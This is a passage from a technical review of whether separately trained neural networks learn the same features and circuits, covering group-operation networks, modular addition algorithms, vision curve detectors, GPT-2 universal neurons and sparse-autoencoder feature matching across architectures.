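The main comparison covered seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five objects (S5) and of six objects (S6), and the even permutations of five objects. For each group, Chughtai and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer and a one-layer transformer, using four seeds for each. They also trained 50 plain networks on S5 from different seeds.

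All the networks fitted the same family of solutions. For every group and both architectures, a few irreducible representations accounted for more than 93 percent of the variation in the input and output weights, averaged over the four seeds. The small number matters because the full set of irreducible representations can describe any weights on the group's elements, so finding some of them in a network is not evidence by itself.

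The representations a network learned depended on the random seed. Among the 50 S5 networks, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than plain networks, despite having more parameters.

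The results show weak rather than strong universality, because the representations differed even between networks with the same architecture and data. Close study of one network revealed only two of the six possible circuits, so Chughtai and colleagues recommend checking any explanation on many models.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads to this family, at least in a simplified setting. The network has two layers, squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and trains on the whole table. With probability one, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. Marchetti and colleagues derived similar weights from symmetry, whereas this proof follows the training process itself. The random starting weights determine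 which representation each neuron learns. If the order of composition doesn't matter, as in modular addition, all the non-trivial representations are equally likely.

### Matrices or cosets?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the permutation experiments on 128 S5 networks and 100 S6 networks with the same architecture, and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign. Instead, almost every neuron responded to cosets. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset.

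Suppose b moves object 1 to position k, and a moves whatever is in position m to position 5. Then ab moves object 1 to position 5 exactly when k = m. A neuron can test this by addition. Its weights turn k into one of the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and turn m into the negative of the corresponding number, so the sum is zero exactly when k = m. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the scores of the 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 5. Another neuron with the signs reversed does the same when the sum is negative. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and position, and together they identify ab.

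The output scores can't show which account is right. The trace of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, and the trace in the standard representation is one less. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, minus one. A network that counts the cosets containing both ab and c produces the same ranking without multiplying any matrices.

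Stander and colleagues therefore intervened inside the networks by replacing ReLU with the absolute value. The coset account implies that only a neuron's distance from zero matters, so this change should not hurt performance. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLUs multiply large matrices, and the coset account was consistent with many choices of weights, some of which would perform badly. Wu and colleagues noticed that the neurons were built around small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. For the standard representation, these are five vectors evenly spaced in four dimensions. A neuron that follows one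 of them uses a single representation and also has a constant response on each coset, so both earlier observations hold.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates, for each input, how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. If the right answer's lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right on that input.

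The coset explanation could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any of 100 networks trained on S5. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the calculation assumes the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. But many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from the proposed circuit, for example by lacking some of its neurons. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier papers reported, so these differences appeared only in a more exact description of the circuits.

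The new account also explains why the standard representation is more common than the standard multiplied by the sign, although both have four dimensions. The circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation, which needs five vectors, takes at least 25 neurons, while its signed version, which needs ten, takes at least 100. This pattern may not hold for other network designs. In He and colleagues' experiments with wide networks that square their inputs, representations with more dimensions were more common because they receive a larger share of the random starting weights.

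### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. The main representations of this group turn each number x into a rotation by the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each frequency gives a different representation.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms found in networks trained to add modulo 59. Both begin by placing the inputs a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb.

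- **Clock:** The network multiplies coordinates to find the point at the angle w(a + b). It then gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues applied to rotations.
- **Pizza:** The network averages the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)).

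The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When a and b lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the circle can't distinguish between their possible sums. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy and three gave 91.4 percent.

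Attention can perform the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires, whereas the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. To test whether this difference matters, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a fixed, uniform version. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher shares. Since the task and data stayed the same, adjusting the architecture seemed to be enough to change the algorithm.

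Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task placed the numbers on clean circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones did. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, but some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

### One abstract algorithm

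*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock, pizza and plain networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset of evenly spaced numbers, and the two cosets share only the number 10.

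The integers modulo a prime such as 59 have no useful cosets. But a neuron with a given frequency still responds strongly to some answers and weakly to others, so its strong responses mark an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and only the right answer scores highly for every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues proved that, for modulus n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the others with high probability. The number of frequencies in trained networks of all three kinds also grew in proportion to log n. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings in networks with up to four layers.

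Plain networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding were an exception. They used about n/2 frequencies, nearly all that exist, and adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations.

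Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock as originally described doesn't arise in practice. They examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons at each frequency formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types of attention also gave nearly identical patterns of neuron responses.

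A plain network that received a and b side by side, instead of added together, was different. Its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes up four dimensions:

torus: (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)
disc: (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

Adding matching coordinates turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as versions of one universal shape. The difference still matters for interpretability, because a linear probe can read the position of a from the torus but not from the disc, which contains only their sums. A probe that works on one network can therefore fail on the other, even if the two share a universal structure.

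### What counts as the same circuit

Whether two of these networks have the same circuit depends on how detailed the description is. Two S5 networks are the same if the description is "each neuron uses one irreducible representation", but often different if the description specifies which representations. Clock and pizza networks differ in how their scores depend on a − b, but they match when both are described as approximate remainder algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues' algorithmic level doesn't determine which description to use, because an algorithm can be described in more or less detail.

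A vague enough description will fit any set of networks that solve the task, so a claim of universality is only as informative as the predictions its description makes. McCracken and colleagues' description predicts how the number of frequencies grows, and Wu and colleagues' is exact enough to prove accuracy for about half of their networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanism without interpreting either. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on toy and pre-trained language models, and it could be useful for architectures that nobody has yet reverse-engineered.

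In the group experiments, findings about one network did not always carry over to the next. If one S5 network uses the sign and standard representations, another may use different ones. But the method worked on every seed and on both architectures. Chughtai and colleagues could measure how much of each representation a network contained, whichever ones it had learned. This is encouraging for the portability of interpretability methods, although they had a complete list of possible features, and no such list exists for language.

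Researchers can get consistent results from a method and still misinterpret them. The same few representations dominated the weights of many networks. Stander and colleagues saw this pattern too, but explained it by cosets instead of matrix multiplication. Training another 50 seeds would have reproduced the pattern without settling which explanation was right. Researchers made progress with tests that the explanations could fail, such as changing the activation function or proving a minimum accuracy. A similar result on a new architecture would need the same kind of test.

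## Neurons that recur in vision and language models

Researchers who compared networks trained on photographs or English text had no list of possible features to check against, so they began with the neurons. Some studied a few neurons closely and then looked for the same kind in other networks. They found striking cases of recurrence. Others correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in another, and found that most neurons have no counterpart even in a network that differs only in its random seed.

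### Curve detectors

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are probably the best-understood neurons in any vision network. They form a family in an early layer and respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern what makes the neurons fire:

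- When the researchers adjusted an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualisation, the result was reliably a curve.
- The photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation. Moderate activation came from less perfect curves.
- On artificial drawings of curves, a neuron fired only near its preferred orientation. It did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
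- As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.

The other three arguments come from the weights. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so the connection from an earlier neuron to a curve detector is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The layer before the curve detectors contains simpler curve detectors. When an early detector and a later one prefer the same orientation, the positive weights between them lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve appear all along the arc. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector in the family to the next. The following layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional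 shapes.

The most demanding check was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded to curves of many radii and orientations in approximately the same way as the originals.

### The same detectors in other vision networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks have between eight and 50 layers and differ in how the layers connect, but all four are convolutional. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet made a systematic comparison.

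They also reported a less obvious feature, the high-low frequency detector, in the same four networks. It fires when one side of its field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, such as where a hummingbird's feathers meet a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described 15 of these neurons in InceptionV1. They had not expected to find such a feature, which makes it less likely that they were reading their own assumptions into the network.

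Schubert and colleagues also worked out how the network builds these detectors. All of them draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to coarse detail. On one side of a detector's field of view, the fine group has positive weights and the coarse group has negative ones, and on the other side the signs are reversed.

To look for this arrangement elsewhere, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of weights as a few patterns. They extracted the two strongest patterns in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, one pattern responded to fine detail and the other to coarse detail, and their weights opposed each other as in InceptionV1. The researchers chose the number of patterns, but the method did not require one to be fine and the other coarse. InceptionV1 has a narrow bottleneck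 between the two layers that might have produced its clean split, but the split also appeared in networks without the bottleneck.

The detectors also sat at similar depths, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. This result comes close to Olah and colleagues' standard of finding the same pattern of weights in each network, but it covers only one step of one circuit. It also doesn't show what share of a network's features recur, because the researchers chose the feature before searching for it.

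### A prediction about brains

Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test of universality. If biologists found a feature in a brain after it was first discovered in artificial networks, that would be extremely strong evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Curve detectors could not provide this test because neuroscientists already believed that animals have them.

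Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images.
2. They trained a convolutional network to predict how each neuron would respond to a new image.
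3. For each neuron, they used the network to create 20 images that differed as much as possible but should all produce at least 85 percent of the neuron's strongest response.
4. They showed these images to the same mice. On average, the real neurons gave about 75 percent of their response to the single best image.

For many neurons, the 20 images had the same two-part structure. One part always contained the same pattern, and the other contained a texture that could shift without weakening the response. About three-quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the part with the texture. Ding and colleagues then filled the objects and backgrounds of photographs with stripes. According to their model, 99 percent of the neurons responded best to an image with a boundary. For 39 percent, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were. Ding and colleagues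 note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries.

The prediction was therefore broadly correct, but the study didn't test it directly. Ding and colleagues were studying which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact, not looking for high-low frequency detectors. They showed the striped images only to the model, which is a convolutional network and might be biased towards the features that such networks usually learn. The recordings do support the two-part structure, since two-part images produced 86 percent of the response to the original 20, compared with 31 percent for images made from a single texture.

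The two kinds of detector also differ, because the groups that feed InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine or coarse detail in general, while the mouse neurons need a particular pattern in the fixed part. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs cut their activity to 55 percent. An earlier draft by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, made a stronger claim in its abstract, which suggested that universal representations govern both kinds of vision. It seems fairer to say that both solve the same problem in a similar way.

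Even so, of all the neuron comparisons, this one is between the most different learning systems. Mice do not learn to see by classifying labelled photographs, as InceptionV1 did, so a feature they share with it probably comes partly from the structure of the visual world. But the two designs are not fully independent, because convolutional networks borrowed the idea of combining simple detectors into more complex ones from neuroscience.

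Methods have also moved in both directions between neuroscience and interpretability. Olah and colleagues studied artificial neurons with two tools from neuroscience, artificial stimuli and tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as orientation. Ding and colleagues synthesised images for mouse neurons in much the same way as researchers do for artificial ones. This worked, but only after considerable adaptation. The technique requires calculating how each pixel affects a neuron, which nobody can do in a living brain, so they first had to train a model of each mouse's neurons.

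### Matching units by correlation

Studying selected neurons closely can't show how common it is for neurons to recur across networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this in *Convergent Learning*, five years before Olah and colleagues published their claim. They trained four networks based on AlexNet from different seeds, and each network classified just under 59 percent of test images correctly. They recorded every unit's activations on the same images and looked for the unit in another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In a convolutional layer, a unit means one detector applied at every position in the image.

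The best-matched units were nearly identical, but many others had no good match. In the first layer, 17 percent of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The figure rose to 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, and got similar results.

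Li and colleagues next tested whether a small group of units in one network could together match a single unit in another. They predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A fairly good prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks share small subspaces, meaning sets of directions that a few units cover together, more reliably than they share individual units.

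One network might use six units to represent variation among faces while another uses five. The two sets could carry the same information, but one-to-one matching would leave one of the six units unmatched.

This conclusion rests only on the first two layers. In the other three, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not say why. The networks may have learned different things there, or the training of the predictor may have failed.

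### Five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2024. They recorded the activations of the MLP neurons in five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens of text. Copies of the same model differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one copy of a model, they calculated its correlation with every neuron in the other four and kept the highest value from each copy.

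A high maximum is not enough to show that two neurons match. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so a search through all of them would turn up some fairly high correlations even if individual neurons had no special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer. This mixes the neurons together but keeps nearly all their information. The score, called excess correlation, is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the other four copies:

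ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ [ max ρ(i, neurons of m) − max ρ(i, mixed neurons of m) ]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and m runs over copies b to e. Take an invented neuron in copy a that fires on legal text:

| | b | c | d | e | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match among the neurons | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Best match among the mixed neurons | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

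Its excess correlation is 0.87 − 0.29 = 0.58. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so this one would qualify. A neuron with means of 0.75 and 0.40 would not, because the difference is only 0.35. It has good matches in the other copies, but random mixtures of neurons match it fairly well too.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) were universal. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, but left the question open. Size cannot fully explain the difference, since Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small.

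Whether a neuron had a counterpart depended little on which copy the researchers searched. On average, a neuron's best match scored only 0.049 higher in the most favourable copy than in the least favourable one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths, as the high-low frequency detectors were.

### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally fire very strongly, as expected of a neuron that responds to a single feature. The activations of other neurons, measured before the non-linearity, typically follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families.

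| Family | What activates the neurons | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly in the first two layers; 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have their own neurons |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as one containing a comma | Most common in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text, whatever the token is | Concentrated at the start of the network |
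| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar properties | Spread throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine or places in Japan | Many respond to any text that is not in English |

Many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 of them respond to the marker at the start of a text. There are therefore fewer distinct universal features than universal neurons. Few of the duplicates have the same weights, so they may respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones.

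Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effects on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons outnumbered them just before the end. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The overall arrangement of neuron types can thus recur in models where researchers have not matched any individual neurons.

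Another role depends on a specific part of the architecture, layer normalisation, which in GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the model calculates the output scores. One neuron in the last layer writes a large vector in a direction that hardly affects any score directly. The rescaling compensates by shrinking everything else in the stream, which brings the scores closer together. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67 percent. Halving the scores keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers this to 51 percent, so the model is less confident. When Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron to higher values, the predictions became more uncertain, while the ranking of the correct token barely changed.

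Entropy neurons appeared in both sizes of GPT-2 studied. Like the neurons that switch off attention heads, they can recur in a new architecture only if it keeps the part they act on, which for entropy neurons is a rescaling step before the output.

### When universal neurons appear and how much they matter

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training and found that 4.74 percent of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through, 5.56 percent at halfway and 5.71 percent at three-quarters. These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of copies separately instead of averaging over all four, and used 5 million tokens.

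Most of the universal neurons had therefore formed before the first checkpoint, so the study doesn't show when they emerged. More than 80 percent of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were.

Nandan and colleagues then set neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Zeroing universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, while zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. The size of this contrast is hard to interpret because the paper describes the non-universal group both as a control and as all the non-universal neurons. If it was all of them, the model lost about 95 percent of its MLP neurons with little effect, which would be very surprising.

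Weight size is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, and removing a neuron with large weights will usually do more damage, whether or not other models have a counterpart. A fairer test would compare universal neurons with other neurons in the same layer that have equally large weights.

### Different networks or the wrong unit?

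The low percentages may mean that networks trained from different seeds learn different features, or that they learn much the same features but distribute them differently among their neurons. If the second explanation is right, comparing neurons is a poor way to find the features the networks share.

The percentages are weak evidence for which reading is right, partly because they depend heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint that Nandan and colleagues studied, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share of universal neurons from 5.7 to 11.3 percent, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4 percent. Comparing models that differ more doesn't settle the matter either, because neuron matching between a transformer and Mamba finds almost nothing, which is consistent with both readings.

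Gurnee and colleagues saw their result as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The bell-shaped activations of the non-universal neurons fit this view. A neuron that mixes many features would have a counterpart only if another network happened to mix the same ones. The small shared subspaces that Li and colleagues found in the first two layers also fit this view.

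However, some differences between networks are real, as with the small networks that learned different representations of the same group. The deeper layers of AlexNet may be another example, since even a weighted sum of all the units in one network predicted the units of another poorly.

Comparing networks neuron by neuron can hide what they have in common. Suppose one network has eight curve detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart around the circle of orientations, and another has ten, spaced 36 degrees apart. If both start at 0 degrees, only the detectors at 0 and 180 degrees match exactly, even though both networks represent the orientation of a curve.

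*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and recovered features that closely matched the known curve neurons. It also found curve features at several orientations where no curve neuron was known. The network already represented these features, but a catalogue of its neurons would have missed them.

More recent work also questions whether single directions are the right unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that neurons and SAE features both break up one continuous object, the closed loop that activations trace as a curve's orientation makes a full turn. Its alternative to the SAE lets a feature be a small subspace instead of one direction. One such feature was active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. If this is right, two networks could represent curves in the same way even if neither their neurons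 nor their SAE features matched one to one.

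## Sparse-autoencoder features matched across models

If separately trained networks learn much the same features but spread them over different neurons, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should reveal the shared features. SAEs also make it easier to compare architectures, since Mamba, a state-space model, has a residual stream but no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. The results look like good evidence for universality across architectures. However, an SAE describes every model as a sparse sum of directions, whether or not the model works that way, so some of the agreement between models may come from the SAEs, as may much of the disagreement.

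### The matching procedure

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. The two models are similar in size, learned from the same collection of text and split text into the same tokens, so architecture is the main difference between them. The comparison had four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models. Each SAE had 24,576 features, which gave about 295,000 for Pythia and 590,000 for Mamba.
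2. Run both models on the same million tokens of text and record how strongly each feature fires on each token.
3. For each Pythia feature, calculate its correlation with every Mamba feature in every layer, and keep the highest value.
4. Average these values over all the Pythia features, and compare the result with baselines.

Written as a formula, the score of Pythia feature i is

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(pᵢ, mⱼ)

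where pᵢ is the list of its activations on the million tokens and mⱼ is the same list for Mamba feature j. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons in much the same way. Because the lists have to line up token by token, the method works only on models that share a tokenizer.

As with neurons, the best of 590,000 candidates will look fairly good by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity. They also made two comparisons that should produce better matches than Mamba. They searched for Pythia's features in a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

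The average score was 0.681 across architectures, 0.725 across model seeds and 0.806 across SAE seeds. The random SAE's average would exceed 0.196 less than 1 percent of the time. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Partners tended to be at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its partner around layer 8 of Mamba. When Wang and colleagues searched for matching neurons instead of features, the average score was only 0.291.

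An earlier version of *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used a different sample of web text, OpenWebText, and reported somewhat higher figures of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, with more than 30 percent of features above 0.95. The published version also varied the models and the type of SAE. One variant, the TopK SAE, keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activations.

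| Change to the main experiment | Across architectures | Across model seeds | Across SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

### Why the gaps matter more than the scores

Variation in SAE training accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between the Pythia-Mamba score of 0.681 and a perfect 1. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model averaged only 0.806. Retraining the language model lowered the average by a further 0.081, and replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered it by another 0.044. The score of 0.681 therefore does not mean that Mamba lacks a third of what Pythia represents.

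The scores also depend on choices unrelated to universality. Switching to TopK SAEs lowered all three averages, and switching to computer code raised two of them. The gap between the first two columns varies less, from 0.02 to 0.055 across all rows. This small gap is the best available estimate of how much the change of architecture lowered the scores.

Changing the architecture does not always produce the smallest gap. Among the models with 2.8 billion parameters, it produced a gap of 0.055, compared with 0.031 for changing the seed. Two model sizes are too few to show a trend, but the results for the larger models don't suggest that architecture matters less as models grow.

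The estimate may also make the gap look slightly smaller than it is, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and therefore twice as many candidates for a match. The score also depends on the direction of the search. When Wang and colleagues searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's features, the average score was 0.74, which is higher than the score between two Pythias. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are easier to match. Averages taken over different models' features are therefore not comparable.

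Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by calculating, for each Pythia feature, the gap between its score in Mamba and its score in the second Pythia. For more than 60 percent of features, the two scores were within 0.05 of each other. The researchers conclude that these features are present in both architectures, but this doesn't quite follow, because a feature with no good match in either model would also have a gap near zero.

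Results were weaker for a third architecture, RWKV, which combines elements of transformers and recurrent networks. Pythia's features had an average score of 0.61 in RWKV, and RWKV's features averaged 0.49 in Pythia. The earlier version of the paper suggests that SAE training or some unknown factor may be responsible. Training a second set of SAEs on RWKV would help to settle this by showing how well features match between two sets from the same model.

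### The best matches are mostly simple features

Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations close to 1 were typically features for a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. They had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features from 1 to 4, and simpler Pythia features tended to have better matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. A pair of features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. A Pythia feature for titles and parts of intellectual works had a correlation of only 0.355 with its best match, which responded to long words related to books, videos and events.

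Complex features may have lower correlations across models than single-token features, even when they represent the same thing. For example, two features might fire on the same three tokens of a very long text and nowhere else, one with strengths 4, 2 and 1 and the other with strengths 1, 2 and 4. Their correlation would be about (4×1 + 2×2 + 1×4)/(16 + 4 + 1) = 0.57. A feature for one token usually fires with similar strength each time, so it avoids this problem, but a feature for a broad theme can respond more strongly to some examples than to others.

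An intermediate score can therefore mean that two models represent a theme slightly differently, or that one of them lacks it. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these cases, so they identified no features specific to one architecture. They warn that dictionaries trained jointly on several models have a similar problem. Scores below about 0.2 did not help either, because most features with such scores had no discernible meaning.

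Single-token features are also the least informative ones to match. In both architectures, the residual stream carries the token's identity from the start and keeps it unless later layers erase it. A semicolon feature in both models is therefore weak evidence of what they learned from their training data. Matches between complex features would be better evidence. For these, the gap between the scores for Mamba and the second Pythia is more useful than either score alone, because complexity lowers both.

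### Comparing how features are arranged

Even if two SAEs contain different features, the features they share might be arranged in similar ways. For example, the directions for months might lie close together in both models and far from the directions for emotions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on pairs of transformers from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They first paired features by correlation, as Wang and colleagues did, and then compared the dictionary directions of the paired features in two ways:

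- **Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** reduces each set of directions to its main components and measures how well a linear map can line them up.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** calculates the distance between every two features in one model, does the same for their partners in the other, and checks whether the distances have a similar ranking.

For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, although shuffling reduced it to almost zero. One would expect this difference between SVCCA and RSA if the models' features were related by a linear map that stretches some directions more than others, because SVCCA allows for such maps while RSA, like CKA, gives them lower scores.

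Groups of related features also matched across models. In one comparison of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Most of the groups tested in the Gemma models matched too, but 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that could have arisen by chance.

These results apply to a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. They also required the two features in a pair to share at least one of the words that activated them most. Typically about 20 percent of pairs remained, but only 7 percent did in the comparison of two Llama models. The filter makes pairs that already look alike more likely to remain, but it does not guarantee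 that the features are arranged similarly in both models. Some sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

Lan and colleagues' results support the claim that models share part of a feature space, which is weaker than the claim that they share a list of features. All the models they studied were transformers, so the results don't show whether features would be arranged similarly in a different architecture.

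### A comparison with unequal dictionaries

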